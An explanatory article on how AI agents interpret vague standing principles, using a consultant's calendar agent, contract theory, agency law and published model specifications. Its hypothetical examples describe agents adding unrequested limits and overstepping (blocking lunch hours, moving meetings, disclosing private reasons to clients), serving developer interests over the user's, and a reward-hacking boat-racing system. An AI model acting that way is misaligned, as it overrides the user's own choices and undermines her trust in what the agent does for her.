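# Vague values as instructions to AI agents: how principles such as "respect my work-life balance" are interpreted, enforced and audited

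## What does it mean to give an agent a value instead of a task?

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, uses software tools to act on behalf of a person, called the user. It does so with little or no review of each step. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide by Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, defines agents more briefly as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop".

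*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) describes the loop in which an agent works. The model receives the user's request and any other text provided as context, then picks a tool and fills in its parameters. For a calendar, it might pick a tool that answers invitations and fill in the invitation's name and the word "accept". The tool runs, and its output returns to the model as text. The model then calls another tool, asks the user a question, or writes a final answer once the task is complete. Some calls, such as those that make a payment or send an email, are hard or impossible to undo.

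Companies now sell such agents to the general public. OpenAI launched personal agents called "dots" in September 2026. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* lists scheduling meetings, arranging travel and budgeting among their jobs, and names Meta's Muse and Google's Gemini Spark as competitors. By December the cheaper ChatGPT Plus plan included dots worldwide, and OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* advertised them as assistants that "learn what matters to you" and take on "ongoing responsibilities", which are different from tasks.

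A task such as "Move my Tuesday review to Wednesday" has an end state. The agent can stop once it gets there, and anyone who opens the calendar can tell whether it did. "Respect my work-life balance" is a standing principle, a value or guideline in natural language that applies to everything the agent does. The agent can violate it on any day but never finish it. The principle affects choices within other tasks, such as which slot to offer a client or whether to send an email at ten at night. It is also harder to check than a task, because the user has to review many small decisions instead of one result, and she delegated those decisions to avoid that work.

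People want to give agents principles because nobody can write a separate instruction for every promise that a future booking might break. *Avatar Intelligence* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) argues for personal agents that represent a user's goals, values and constraints across tasks and over time. In one of its scenarios, a work trip clashes with a parent–teacher meeting that the user promised weeks earlier to attend. An assistant that considers only the trip may simply clear the calendar. The proposed agent would first look for a later departure and, if neither obligation could move, bring the clash back to the user. The paper presents a research agenda, so the scenario describes a goal and doesn't show that agents behave this way.

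Calendar work is also among the things people say they would hand over. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 289 US adults who had used AI before. Each respondent rated one randomly drawn activity from each of nine areas of life, out of 45 activities in total, saying how much of it they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it. On a scale from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire amount), travel (2.40) and communication (2.37) had the highest averages, and mental health and emotional support had the lowest (1.51). Respondents chose "the entire amount" in only 15.0% of all answers, but in 25.3% of answers about communication, the area that includes appointment scheduling.

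Respondents who wanted any automation then described how the AI should do the job. Of the usable answers on appointment scheduling, 76.8% asked it to act or produce the result itself. One participant, though, wanted it to find the times and then "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Wheeler and colleagues call this preference "bounded autonomy", meaning that the AI does much of the work and the human keeps authority over the decisions that matter. Their coding supports the label less firmly than their quotations do, since only 8.8% of usable answers across all activities explicitly kept review, approval or the final decision for the human. Respondents were also judging imagined agents, most of the respondents knew AI well, and on average fewer than 60 people rated each activity. The survey gives some evidence that people would let an agent run a calendar, but because all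 45 activities were tasks, it gives no evidence about which values they would ask the agent to respect.

### The consultant's calendar

Take a consultant whose agent can accept, decline and move meetings without asking her. Among its standing instructions she writes "respect my work-life balance". A client then asks for a call on Thursday at 18:30, and the slot is free. She could reasonably have meant any of these:

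- **Evenings off.** No work after 18:00 or at weekends.
- **Weekly cap.** No more than a certain number of hours a week, say 45. By Thursday evening she will have worked 36.
- **Family first.** Family commitments take priority, and the rest of her time is flexible. She has none on Thursday evening.

Each of these is a reading of the principle, meaning an interpretation precise enough to determine which actions it allows. The "evenings off" reading forbids the call, while the "weekly cap" and "family first" readings allow it. An agent could therefore accept or decline the call in good faith and, either way, do what she did not want.

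It would be convenient if the readings ran from strict to lenient, because a cautious agent could then pick the strictest. They don't. Two more requests make this plain:

| Request | Evenings off | Weekly cap | Family first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client call, Thursday 18:30, 36 hours worked, nothing on at home | Forbids | Allows | Allows |
| Project review, Friday 16:00, 45 hours already worked, nothing on at home | Allows | Forbids | Allows |
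| Client call, Wednesday 15:00, 20 hours worked, her son's school play at the same time | Allows | Allows | Forbids |

An agent could decline any request that at least one reading forbids, but it would then decline all three, and declining is itself an action that affects a client.

### Vagueness, ambiguity, underspecification and conflict

The word "vague" covers at least four separate problems with the consultant's sentence, and they need different fixes.

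A phrase is *ambiguous* when it has two or more distinct readings. "Work-life balance" can refer to a boundary in the day, an amount of work or an order of priorities. "Respect" is ambiguous as well. It may mean only that the agent should add no new evening work, or it may mean that the agent should clear the evening work already in the calendar. An agent that follows the second reading will move meetings that nobody mentioned.

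A word is *vague* when it has borderline cases. Choosing one reading of an ambiguous instruction does not remove vagueness, because that reading can still have borderline cases. Suppose the consultant decides that she meant evenings and writes "no late meetings". A meeting at 22:00 is late and one at 14:00 is not, but one at 17:45 is a borderline case. Replacing "late" with "after 18:00" settles that case, but "work" has borderline cases too, such as a drink with a client or ten minutes of reading on the sofa before a morning meeting.

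An instruction is *underspecified* when its words and the available context do not settle which action the user wants. She and her colleagues distinguish this from ambiguity, which is a property of language alone. Underspecification also depends on what else the agent has to go on, so the same words can be underspecified in one setting and clear in another. The Thursday request may be fairly easy to decide if the consultant's calendar shows that she has declined every evening call for a year, but not if the calendar is new. Ambiguity causes trouble when the readings that remain open disagree about the action at hand, but it can also be harmless. For example, every reading of the consultant's instruction allows a call on Tuesday at 10:00 in a quiet week with nothing on at home, so the agent can accept the call without knowing which reading she had in mind.

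She and colleagues describe an agent that is told to "handle" a request for payment and pays it, though it could also have refused, notified the user or asked what to do. They call this *interpretation-level misalignment*, meaning that the agent acts on one of several plausible interpretations without support from the context and without asking. On their account, the agent would be at fault even if the user happened to want the bill paid, because the context didn't support that choice. This standard is sensible for a single payment but demanding for a standing principle such as "respect my work-life balance", because the same question can arise with every invitation and an agent that asked each time would leave much of the work to the user.

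The fourth difficulty is *conflict* between principles. Suppose the consultant has also written "never keep a client waiting", and this client can talk at no other time that week. Even if she spells out that balance means evenings off, the agent should decline under one principle and accept under the other. It needs a ranking of the two, which more precise wording of either would not provide. Without a ranking, the outcome may be close to chance. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, the documentation on standing instructions for its coding agent Claude Code, warns that when two rules contradict each other, Claude "may pick one arbitrarily".

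### How the principle reaches the model

A language model works from its context window, the limited stretch of text it can take into account when it produces its next output. The window holds the system prompt (instructions that come before the conversation), descriptions of the tools, the messages so far and any data the agent has fetched. The consultant's principle can affect the Thursday call only if its words, or some trace of them, are in the window when the model handles the client's invitation.

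A developer can write the principle into the system prompt. More often, a user puts it in a file or a settings page, and software copies it into the agent's context window. Claude Code keeps such instructions in a plain text file called CLAUDE.md, which it loads at the start of every session as a message after the system prompt. Claude also writes its own notes from the user's corrections and preferences, and Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of their index file, whichever comes first. ChatGPT's memory began as a list of saved memories, which it wrote when the user gave a strong cue such as "remember". Since April 2025, according to OpenAI, it has also curated memories from past chats in the background. When an agent relies on notes it wrote itself, it may be working from a paraphrase of what the user said.

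OpenClaw, a personal agent that users install and configure themselves, divides the material among several files. SOUL.md holds "persona, boundaries, tone", AGENTS.md holds operating instructions, and USER.md describes the user. "Respect my work-life balance" is both a boundary and an operating instruction, so the consultant could put it in either SOUL.md or AGENTS.md. The choice matters because, according to OpenClaw's *System prompt*, the main agent receives all of these files, while a sub-agent (a helper that the main agent starts for part of a job) receives only AGENTS.md and a file of notes on tools. If the sentence is in SOUL.md and the main agent passes the scheduling to a sub-agent, the sub-agent won't have the sentence unless the main agent repeats it.

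A principle is also less directly connected to the agent's action than a task is. She and colleagues built their safety check around the user's request, the tools' documentation, and the history of earlier calls and outputs. They mention system instructions and long-term memory as possible additions. The consultant's sentence is in one of those. The agent acts in response to a client's invitation, which doesn't mention her evenings.

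### Three failures with the same result

Suppose the consultant meant that she wanted her evenings off, but on Thursday afternoon she finds that the agent has accepted the 18:30 call. She cannot tell from the calendar alone which of three failures occurred.

The agent may have *misread the principle*. It had the principle in its context, took it to mean a weekly cap, counted 36 hours and accepted. How much of a mistake this was depends on what the agent could have known. It overlooked good evidence if a note from last month recorded that she never takes calls after six, but without such a note it was guessing at what she meant.

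Or the agent may have *understood the principle correctly but not acted on it*. It may have taken the sentence to mean evenings off and accepted anyway, perhaps because the client called the matter urgent. The makers of these systems acknowledge that this can happen. Anthropic describes the contents of CLAUDE.md as "context, not enforced configuration" and does not guarantee strict compliance, "especially for vague or conflicting instructions". It advises users to keep the file under 200 lines because longer files reduce adherence. OpenClaw calls the safety instructions in its system prompt "advisory". These admissions are credible because companies have little reason to exaggerate weaknesses in their own products, but neither company gives a failure rate.

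*The principle may also have dropped out of the context* before the invitation arrived. Agents that run for a long time fill their context windows, and many then go through compaction, in which the model summarises the conversation so far and continues from the summary. Anthropic warns that overly aggressive compaction can lose subtle details whose importance shows only later. A passing remark on Monday about work-life balance is such a detail. Claude Code rereads the project's main CLAUDE.md from disk after compaction, but an instruction the user gave only in conversation can disappear. OpenClaw can also lose text from a long file, because by default it cuts each file off at 12,000 characters when copying it into the context window.

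The second and third failures can be hard to tell apart. Models recall information less accurately as the amount of text in the window grows, a finding Anthropic calls *context rot*, so a principle can be present in the window and have very little effect. Stored principles also go stale, as OpenAI concedes saved memories tend to do. An agent that faithfully applies last year's family schedule has neither lost the principle nor disobeyed it.

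The three failures need different repairs. Clearer wording can help prevent misreading, but it doesn't help if the instruction never reached the model, and it can't force an agent to comply. Loss from the context is the easiest of the three for a user to check. In Claude Code, `/memory` lists the instruction files loaded in the current session, and in OpenClaw, `/context list` compares the size of each file with the amount loaded into the context window. Neither command would show the consultant how her agent had interpreted the instruction.

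## Why can a value not be written down completely?

To leave her agent nothing to interpret, the consultant would have to replace "respect my work-life balance" with a list that gives the right answer to every request. For the Thursday call, the list has to cover the time of the call, the hours she has already worked and whether anything is on at home. It probably also needs to cover the client's importance, the length of the call and whether she can take it from her kitchen. Ten yes-or-no features produce 2^10 = 1,024 combinations, and twenty produce more than a million. She wouldn't need a separate rule for each combination, since one general clause can cover thousands of them, but she would need to name all the features in advance, which she can't do.

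### Incomplete contracts

Economists know this problem from contracts. When one person (the principal) hires another (the agent), the ideal document would be a *complete contingent contract*, an enforceable agreement that fixes the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) collects the reasons real contracts fall short of this. People can't foresee every case. Working out and drafting a term may take more effort than the term is worth. Some facts can't go into a contract because the parties can't observe them, a court couldn't verify them, or nobody can describe them unambiguously.

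The consultant's list has all of these problems. She didn't foresee that her son would get a part in the school play. She could write a clause about clients in distant time zones, but she has had only one such client in three years. How tired she is often decides the matter for her, but no calendar records that, and she would struggle to define it.

Contracts can also look complete when they aren't. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The parties presumably don't mean to require delivery if a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or payment if the peas are rotten. "No meetings after 18:00" looks just as complete, but it leaves unclear whether the consultant's 18:15 video appointment with her doctor would be allowed.

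Some gaps are deliberate. People who expect to learn more later may sign a short contract now and plan to renegotiate it, or leave the hard cases to a court that will have better information. Similarly, the consultant doesn't know in January what her spring will look like, so a short principle that she revises in March may serve her better than a long list based on guesses.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply this argument to reward functions, which give a learning system a numerical score for each action in each situation. Designers write these functions with certain situations in mind, and the functions can fail badly in others. In a boat-racing game, an OpenAI system rewarded for points learned to circle the targets that gave points and never finished the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that such misspecification is "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

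The consultant is writing a sentence for an already trained model to interpret, so her task is closer to drafting a contract than to writing a reward function. The reasons contracts are incomplete apply to her sentence almost unchanged.

Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, extend the argument to agents that buy and search on people's behalf. They think it is infeasible to specify someone's preferences fully for choices that involve many factors, for the same reasons that it is infeasible to write a complete contract. They expect the user to get something worse than she would have chosen herself. If many agents err in the same direction, they also expect market prices to stop reflecting what people want. The errors cancel out only if each buyer is small and the mistakes are independent and average zero. Independence also looks doubtful for agents that manage calendars. If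 thousands of people use the same model and it interprets "balance" as free evenings, their agents will all move calls into the same afternoons.

Hadfield and Koh also describe a mathematical model by Liang (2025) in which AI "clones" search for partners on behalf of the people they represent. When enough traits matter, people do better by meeting just two candidates in person than by having clones with even small errors search an infinite population. The model is about matching and includes no data on real agents, but it gives some reason to expect trouble with a value like balance, which depends on many things at once.

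Writing down only the part of a value that is easy to measure can even be harmful. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield take this point from the economists Holmström and Milgrom, who argued in 1991 that a school may do better to pay teachers a flat salary than to pay them by test results, because the bonus draws effort away from teaching that tests don't measure. The easily measured part of the consultant's value is what time of day she works. An agent trained and scored only on keeping her evenings free might well fill her lunch breaks. The effect should be weaker for an agent that merely reads her rule, because it isn't trained to raise a score, but the rule still gives it no reason to protect her lunch.

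### What fills the gaps between people

Contracts work despite their gaps because people read them against a shared background. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield illustrate this with a robot that has learned to move boxes across an empty room. If somebody later puts a vase in its path and the reward covers only boxes, the robot won't avoid it. A human mover who is paid per box, under a contract that doesn't mention vases, walks around it. She knows that courts and custom add implied terms to the written ones. If she breaks the vase, she may lose her job, get a bad reputation, feel ashamed or have to pay for it. Her employer can rely on her knowing this, so the contract can stay short.

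An AI agent has part of this background. Language models learn from enormous amounts of text in which people praise, blame and make excuses, and a current model can easily work out that the mover should avoid breaking the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield asked for roughly this ability in 2018, when they called for systems that could predict which actions a community would condemn. They thought building a fixed set of norms into a machine was as hopeless as writing a complete contract, because the right action changes if the boxes hold urgently needed medical equipment or if the vase is sacred.

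Courts and reputation don't directly restrain an agent, because it owns nothing a court could take and has no career to lose. The company that sells it has money and a reputation, but a threat to either affects the agent only if the company changes the product. As a substitute for guilt, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest designing systems to assign a loss to actions that people would judge wrongful. Training for today's models includes something similar, since people or other models rate their outputs and the training makes low-rated ones less likely.

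Even a perfect grasp of social norms would not settle whether the consultant should take the Thursday call. Almost everyone agrees about the vase, but not about client calls at 18:30, which some of her colleagues take every week and others would never take. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield treat learning a community's norms and learning a person's preferences as separate research programmes. "Respect my work-life balance" depends mostly on her preferences, so knowledge of social norms, which is the kind models have most of, helps least with it.

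### Open texture

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave a different explanation of why wording cannot settle every case. In 1958 he used the example of a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly forbids cars, but it is unclear whether it also forbids bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. In *The Concept of Law* (1961) he called this feature of rules *open texture*. A general term has a core of clear cases, surrounded by cases that the term alone does not settle.

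Hart traced open texture to two human limits. Lawmakers can't foresee every combination of facts, which is also the economists' point, and lawmakers' aims are unsettled too. Whoever banned vehicles from the park wanted it to be quiet and safe, and was thinking of cars. They had not weighed a little quiet against a child's pleasure in an electric toy car, so somebody has to make that choice when a child arrives with one.

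Hart's account goes further than the economic argument, which mostly concerns a person who knows what she wants but finds it impractical to write it all down. In Hart's account, she may not have decided yet. The consultant may have to make up her mind about whether ten minutes of reading on the sofa counts as work when someone asks her. In that case, an agent that guessed beforehand didn't misread her, because she had no view yet. If she complains afterwards, her complaint rests partly on a decision she made after the agent had acted.

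Lon Fuller, a legal philosopher at Harvard, replied to Hart in the same year that a reader who ignores a rule's purpose can misapply even a clear word. He imagined local patriots who want to mount a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but it is far from obvious that the ban should keep it out. Similarly, the consultant's birthday dinner at 19:00 is a calendar entry with six guests, and software that applied "no meetings after 18:00" to every such entry would cancel it. Lawyers have developed canons of interpretation for difficult texts, and some researchers now try them on instructions to AI.

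### When is a rule worth writing?

The consultant can still choose how much to settle in advance. "Nothing after 18:00" is a rule that decides cases before they arise, while "Be reasonable about evenings" is a standard that leaves them to judgement. Louis Kaplow, a law professor and economist, compared the two in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). A rule takes more work to write because its content has to be decided beforehand, whereas a standard takes more work to apply because someone has to interpret it each time. A rule therefore tends to be the better choice when similar cases come up often, and a standard when they are rare or varied.

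Suppose the consultant needs 60 minutes to think through and write a rule for evening requests. Under a standard, the agent brings each request to her and she spends 3 minutes on it. The rule and the standard take the same total time at 60 / 3 = 20 requests. With more requests than that, the rule takes less of her time.

That calculation assumes the rule always gives the answer she would have given. Suppose it gets one request in ten wrong, and each mistake takes her 15 minutes of apologies and rebooking. This adds an average of 1.5 minutes per request, and the break-even point moves to 60 / (3 − 1.5) = 40 requests.

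| Evening requests | Standard, 3 minutes each | Rule that never errs | Rule that errs once in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 minutes | 60 minutes | 75 minutes |
| 20 | 60 minutes | 60 minutes | 90 minutes |
| 40 | 120 minutes | 60 minutes | 120 minutes |
| 100 | 300 minutes | 60 minutes | 210 minutes |

If each mistake costs 30 minutes, repairs alone come to 3 minutes per request and the rule never pays for itself.

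The 20 requests also have to be of the same kind. The consultant gets one evening request a week, so she reaches 20 in about five months, and even a slightly faulty rule could be worth an hour of her time. Clashes with family events come up perhaps three times a year, so reaching 20 would take almost seven years, and her son may have left school by then. It makes sense for her to write a rule about evening calls and leave family clashes to judgement.

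An AI agent can apply the standard itself, which cuts her 3 minutes per request to nearly zero. But she also loses time to the agent's mistakes. If it misjudges one request in five and each mistake takes 15 minutes, she loses an average of 3 minutes per request, which is all the time she had saved. Kaplow also counted the effort of finding out in advance what the law requires, which is usually greater under a standard. Her clients can plan around "no calls after 18:00" but not around an agent's idea of what is reasonable.

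### How the law of agency handles the gap

Courts dealt with assistants who acted on incomplete instructions long before software agents existed, using the law of agency. American judges often consult the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a non-binding summary that the American Law Institute published in 2006. Section 2.02, as quoted by Open Casebook, an online collection of legal textbooks, says that an agent's actual authority covers what the principal designated or implied and also "acts necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives". This authority depends on what the agent "reasonably understands" the principal to want. A mechanic told to repair the brakes can pick up a half-inch socket without asking permission, but the instruction doesn't allow him to open a laboratory for new braking technology.

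*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) discusses a borderline case. At 3 p.m., a boss hands her assistant a document that must reach an office 250 miles away by 9 a.m. the next day. She says it is urgent and picks up the phone. The assistant sends it by FedEx for $150, although UPS would have charged $100 and the postal service $75. Desai and Riedl think he probably had authority to do so, because she had stressed the urgency and set no price limit, and FedEx is an ordinary choice.

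The assistant has actual authority only if he reasonably believes that his boss consents to the act. It is unclear what it would mean for a program to believe this. Reasonableness is easier to apply to a program, because anyone can ask what a sensible person would have done with the same calendar, notes and messages. An agent could reasonably accept the 18:30 call if it had only a new calendar to go on, but not if it could see a year of declined evening calls.

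An agent can interpret an instruction reasonably and still get it wrong. Desai and Riedl report that, according to the *Restatement*'s commentary, a principal who grants wide discretion may later regret it, but the agent's reasonable acts within that discretion still bind her. "Respect my work-life balance" grants very wide discretion. By the standards for human agents, the consultant would therefore be bound by many acts based on a misreading of it, which she might not expect.

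Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, relate implied authority to what computer scientists call *value alignment*, the effort to make a system act in line with human values when its stated objective is incomplete. Lawyers and computer scientists both accept that instructions leave things out and have ways of dealing with it. But Riedl and Desai think computer science has neglected loyalty and the position of third parties.

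A human agent has a duty of loyalty to act for the principal's benefit alone, so the principal doesn't have to list every way the agent might take advantage of her. Desai and Riedl imagine an AI agent told to buy a phonograph for under $450. It pays $350, although another shop sells the same model for $300. The agent's maker might earn a commission from the more expensive shop, or that shop might campaign against animal cruelty, a cause the agent's training favours. Either way, the purchase is within budget and the buyer may never notice. The second case matters most for standing principles, because the developer's values fill a gap that the user thought her own would fill. Developers commonly train models to be helpful, honest and harmless. Desai and Riedl want to add loyalty, along with disclosure that an AI agent is acting for a user.

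*Agents Aren't Agents*, an anonymous position paper under review for the ICLR 2026 conference, argues that such loyalty is impossible. Model trainers, hosting companies, app developers and users all shape what an agent does, so it cannot serve the user alone. The paper adds that an agent that did so would also help the user commit fraud. The fraud argument seems weak, because human agents owe loyalty too, and that doesn't oblige them to break the law. Divided control is a real obstacle, but a company could still rule out secret commissions, which would deal with part of the problem.

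An agent's mistakes can affect third parties who never saw its instructions. A client who receives a confirmation for 18:30 does not know that the consultant has a principle about evening work. For human agents, the law protects the client through apparent authority. Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2024) explains that the principal is responsible if something she said or did led the third party to reasonably believe that the agent could act for her. A consultant who lets software send confirmations in her name has arguably done that. If the booking is for a paid session, she might have to honour it or compensate the client, even though it violates her principle.

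People can be bound by terms they have never seen. The American Law Institute's *11th Circuit Court of Appeals Cites Restatement 3rd of Agency* (2018) describes a case in which roofers ordered and opened packages of shingles that had contract terms printed on them. The court held that the terms bound the homeowners who had hired the roofers. An agent that clicks "I agree" on a booking site puts its user in a similar position.

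Desai and Riedl are not very worried about third parties in online shopping, where logins, card checks and refunds already protect sellers. Those systems do little for a client who rearranges her evening for a call that the agent then cancels.

### Who pays for a misreading?

Among people, the limits of authority also determine who pays. In an example from Riedl and Desai, a boss allows her assistant to spend up to $100 on a delivery, but he spends $150. If that goes beyond his authority, he owes the extra $50. If he stays within it and pays out of his own pocket, she has to reimburse him.

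Software cannot pay compensation, so the loss falls on the user unless she can pass it on to the company that provides the agent. *Agents Aren't Agents* gives reasons to doubt that she usually can. Contracts can narrow the duties that agency law imposes, and people who accept a large platform's terms of service have no real power to bargain. Statutes set minimum duties for lawyers and estate agents, but no equivalent covers most of the work that AI agents do, such as managing email. A provider can also ask the user to approve each action, so that a bad outcome counts as her own decision. These arguments come from a position paper, not from court rulings.

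The best-known ruling helps customers who rely on an agent more than it helps the users who deploy one. In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot told a customer that he could have a discount that the airline's policy didn't allow. The airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, but a civil tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument in 2024. The consultant would be in the airline's position, because she put the software to work and her client relied on it. Desai and Riedl suggest that product liability, the law on defective goods, fits harm from AI agents better than agency law does, though they concede that the strength of such claims against software makers is unclear.

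### Does a capable assistant need a complete specification?

Good human assistants manage without ever getting a complete specification. One objection to worrying about completeness is that a capable model should manage too, and that the worry is left over from when robots were less capable.

Much of this is right. Incomplete instructions are normal, and the economists themselves concluded that people should design for incompleteness. Models have also become much better at handling it. Riedl and Desai note that training models to follow instructions makes them better at inferring what a request leaves out. Users don't have to tell a current model that "book me a flight" means a seat on a plane to the right city. For most tasks, demanding a full specification would waste the user's time.

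The objection also assumes that the assistant and the agent know the same things. An assistant who has worked with the consultant for two years has seen how she looks the morning after a late call. He knows that she minds Thursdays more than Tuesdays, and roughly why. The agent's only information about her is what is in its context window. Desai and Riedl grant that language models have far more built-in knowledge than earlier software agents had, but add that this doesn't solve the alignment problem. That built-in knowledge is mostly about people in general.

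A more intelligent model can't make up for missing information. Suppose 100 consultants write the same sentence and have identical calendars and notes. Sixty of them mean "evenings off", and forty don't mind an evening call. Their agents all receive the same input, so no agent can tell which kind of consultant it works for. If every agent declines the Thursday evening call, 60 consultants get what they wanted, and no strategy based on that input can do better on average. A better model may get closer to 60 by using the evidence better, but it needs more evidence about the individual consultant to go beyond that.

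A new human assistant faces the same limit on his first day. He would probably ask, or look up how his predecessor handled Thursdays, and after a few months he would rarely need to. An agent can build up the same knowledge only if its software stores the right information. If the software records only that the user declined a Thursday call, the agent lacks the reason, which it needs to decide about a Wednesday call.

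## How does an agent turn a vague value into an action?

When the client's invitation for Thursday at 18:30 arrives, the consultant's agent has to use the instruction "respect my work-life balance" to decide whether to accept or decline. The instruction has to be in the agent's context window. The agent then has to recognize that the instruction is relevant to this invitation, choose an interpretation, weigh it against the other things the consultant wants done, and respond using the calendar tool.

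A model doesn't necessarily go through these steps one by one. Many current models write out some reasoning before they act, and the principle may appear in it, but a model can also produce "accept" without visible sign that the principle played a part. Separating the steps still helps locate a fault, because an agent can get four right and fail at the fifth.

### Noticing that the principle applies

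Suppose the consultant asks her agent to book travel for a Monday morning meeting in another city. The cheapest flight leaves on Sunday at 16:00, her Sunday is empty, and the agent books it. The principle was in the agent's context window, but the agent didn't apply it because the task was about travel, a flight isn't a meeting, and the request didn't mention her private life. She meant "evenings off" to include weekends, and the flight takes up her Sunday afternoon and evening.

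This agent read the principle too narrowly, as applying only to meetings. The same mistake can happen without a calendar entry. Suppose a client asks on Friday afternoon when he can expect comments on a draft, and the agent replies "by Monday morning", which gives the user a weekend's work. If she later checks her calendar to see whether the agent respected her work-life balance, she will find nothing wrong.

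### Settling on a reading

An agent can also read the principle far too broadly. Suppose it declines the Thursday call, which may be right, but then blocks 12:30 to 13:30 every day for lunch, moves an 08:00 meeting to 09:30 because she was sending emails at midnight, and tells the client that she is trying to work less. These extra steps all relate to balance, but she didn't ask for any of them. When researchers measure how models interpret principles, the models seem to lean towards broad readings.

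The usual word for this is paternalism. In Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026), Amanda Askell, a lead author of Anthropic's constitution for Claude, observes that people like others to look out for them "without being paternalistic". That is hard to apply here because the consultant's sentence does invite the agent to look out for her. One workable rule is that the agent may protect a choice she has made but may not make the choice for her. Moving the 08:00 meeting would break this rule, since she agreed to that meeting and never complained about the hour. The Thursday call is harder to judge because the agent doesn't know what she has chosen.

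Another error at this step is to replace the value with something the agent can count. A calendar contains start times, durations and names, but it doesn't show that she ate dinner at her desk. An agent looking for a definite test tends to base it on the data it has, so "balance" becomes "fewer than 45 hours of calendar entries".

Such a proxy can fail even if the agent has picked the right reading. Suppose the consultant did mean a weekly cap of 45 hours. Her calendar shows 36 hours by Thursday evening, so the agent accepts the call. But she has also spent 10 hours on emails and a report without putting them in the calendar, so she has already worked 46 hours.

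### Weighing the principle against the task, and acting

Suppose the agent correctly understands that its user wants her evenings off. On Monday she told it to get a contract renewal signed this week, and the client can only talk on Thursday at 18:30. Declining the call would make the task fail, while accepting it would compromise the principle only slightly. If her weekday evenings run from 18:00 to 23:00, an hour's call takes 4% of her 25 evening hours that week.

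So the agent accepts, and its reasoning looks sound. It will look just as sound next week, when a different client has a different deadline. After ten weeks she has worked ten Thursday evenings, but she can't point to any one decision that was clearly wrong. An agent that weighs each task separately against a standing principle will tend to favour the task, because the harm to the principle only becomes large across many tasks.

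Even when an agent interprets the value correctly, it can still make a mistake in the last step that the consultant has to apologise for. Suppose it decides to decline Thursday's call, which is part of a weekly series. It might decline the whole series, or decline only that call but tell the client that the consultant has promised her son more time at home.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

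Some developers publish behaviour documents that cover how models should handle loose instructions. The Model Spec of 27 October 2025 (OpenAI, 2025) tells OpenAI's models to look past the literal wording to the intent behind it, using the context, background knowledge and the user's history. But a model should never pursue goals "in ways that aren't directly stated or logically dictated by the instructions". In OpenAI's example, a model helping a user who is having trouble with a colleague may suggest what to say, but may not message the colleague on its own initiative.

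That limit rules out most of what the paternalistic agent does, since "respect my work-life balance" doesn't logically require a lunch hour. The limit helps less with the Thursday call, because the client is waiting for an answer and either answer affects the consultant.

If the user's intent stays unclear, OpenAI wants the model to make a safe guess, state its assumptions and ask questions where appropriate. An agent should lean towards caution and limit the expected irreversible harm from a misunderstanding. With a calendar, the cautious action isn't obvious. The agent can accept a call and cancel later, losing some goodwill, but a client who receives a refusal may soon hire someone else. A holding reply, such as "I'll confirm tomorrow", is easier to reverse than accepting or refusing.

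The Model Spec also says that when models have to guess, they should generally assume that a user's goals and preferences resemble those of "an average, reasonable human being". This avoids many unnecessary questions. But if most people would decline an 18:30 call, an agent without other evidence will wrongly decline it for consultants who don't mind one, like the forty in the earlier example.

OpenAI's rules on authority affect whether a task overrides a principle. Instructions from OpenAI outrank those from developers, which outrank those from users. When two instructions at the same level contradict each other, the later one replaces the earlier one. If the software passes the consultant's principle to the model as a user message, it has the same rank as her tasks. A model could then decide that Monday's order to get the renewal signed contradicts the principle she wrote in January, and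 drop the principle. OpenAI makes this less likely by telling models to presume that earlier context still applies when that is plausible, and a sensible agent would first ask the client for a daytime slot.

The client's invitation reaches the model through a tool, and by default text from tools has no authority. The agent should consider the word "urgent" as information but doesn't have to obey it. But if the consultant's firm built the agent and wrote "accept all client calls" into the developer's instructions, that instruction would outrank her principle, and she might never see it.

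In September 2025, OpenAI added rules for agents. An agent must keep to an agreed "scope of autonomy", which covers which sub-goals it may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when it must stop for approval. It may not leave that scope even if doing so seems to be in the user's best interest. OpenAI suggests recording the scope in a form with fields for the permitted tools, a latest time, a maximum cost, constraints on tools and free text. "Respect my work-life balance" would go in the free text, which is the only field that ordinary software can't check.

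OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list later updates to the Model Spec on 18 December 2025 and 18 August 2026. The summaries of these updates cover teenage users, false premises and various small edits, but mention no change to how models should interpret instructions.

Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution* on 21 January 2026 and uses it in training. In it, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) ask Claude to interpret instructions neither too literally nor too liberally, and to attend to goals and standards that people leave unstated. In its announcement, Anthropic said it wants models to "apply broad principles rather than mechanically following specific rules". The company says rules misfire in situations nobody anticipated, but it grants that they make a model more predictable, transparent and testable, and it keeps a few for the highest stakes.

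An agent that works this way should handle the consultant's birthday dinner well, whereas one following the rule "no meetings after 18:00" would cancel it. But it is also less predictable, as Anthropic concedes, since two such agents might make different decisions about Thursday.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) defends the company's more explicit approach. It argues that intelligence alone doesn't tell a model which trade-offs to make between values, though intelligence can often replace detailed rules in a field like mathematics, where an answer is right or wrong. The post describes "Be honest" as "a good value, but not a complete decision procedure". It adds that a model rarely knows the user's full situation, and that ambiguity causes more serious problems as models act more on their own.

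To make up for this, OpenAI spells out where honesty may conflict with warmth and uses pairs of acceptable and unacceptable answers to show how its principles apply. Its model therefore gets more guidance than the two words that name the value, while the consultant's agent gets only a four-word instruction.

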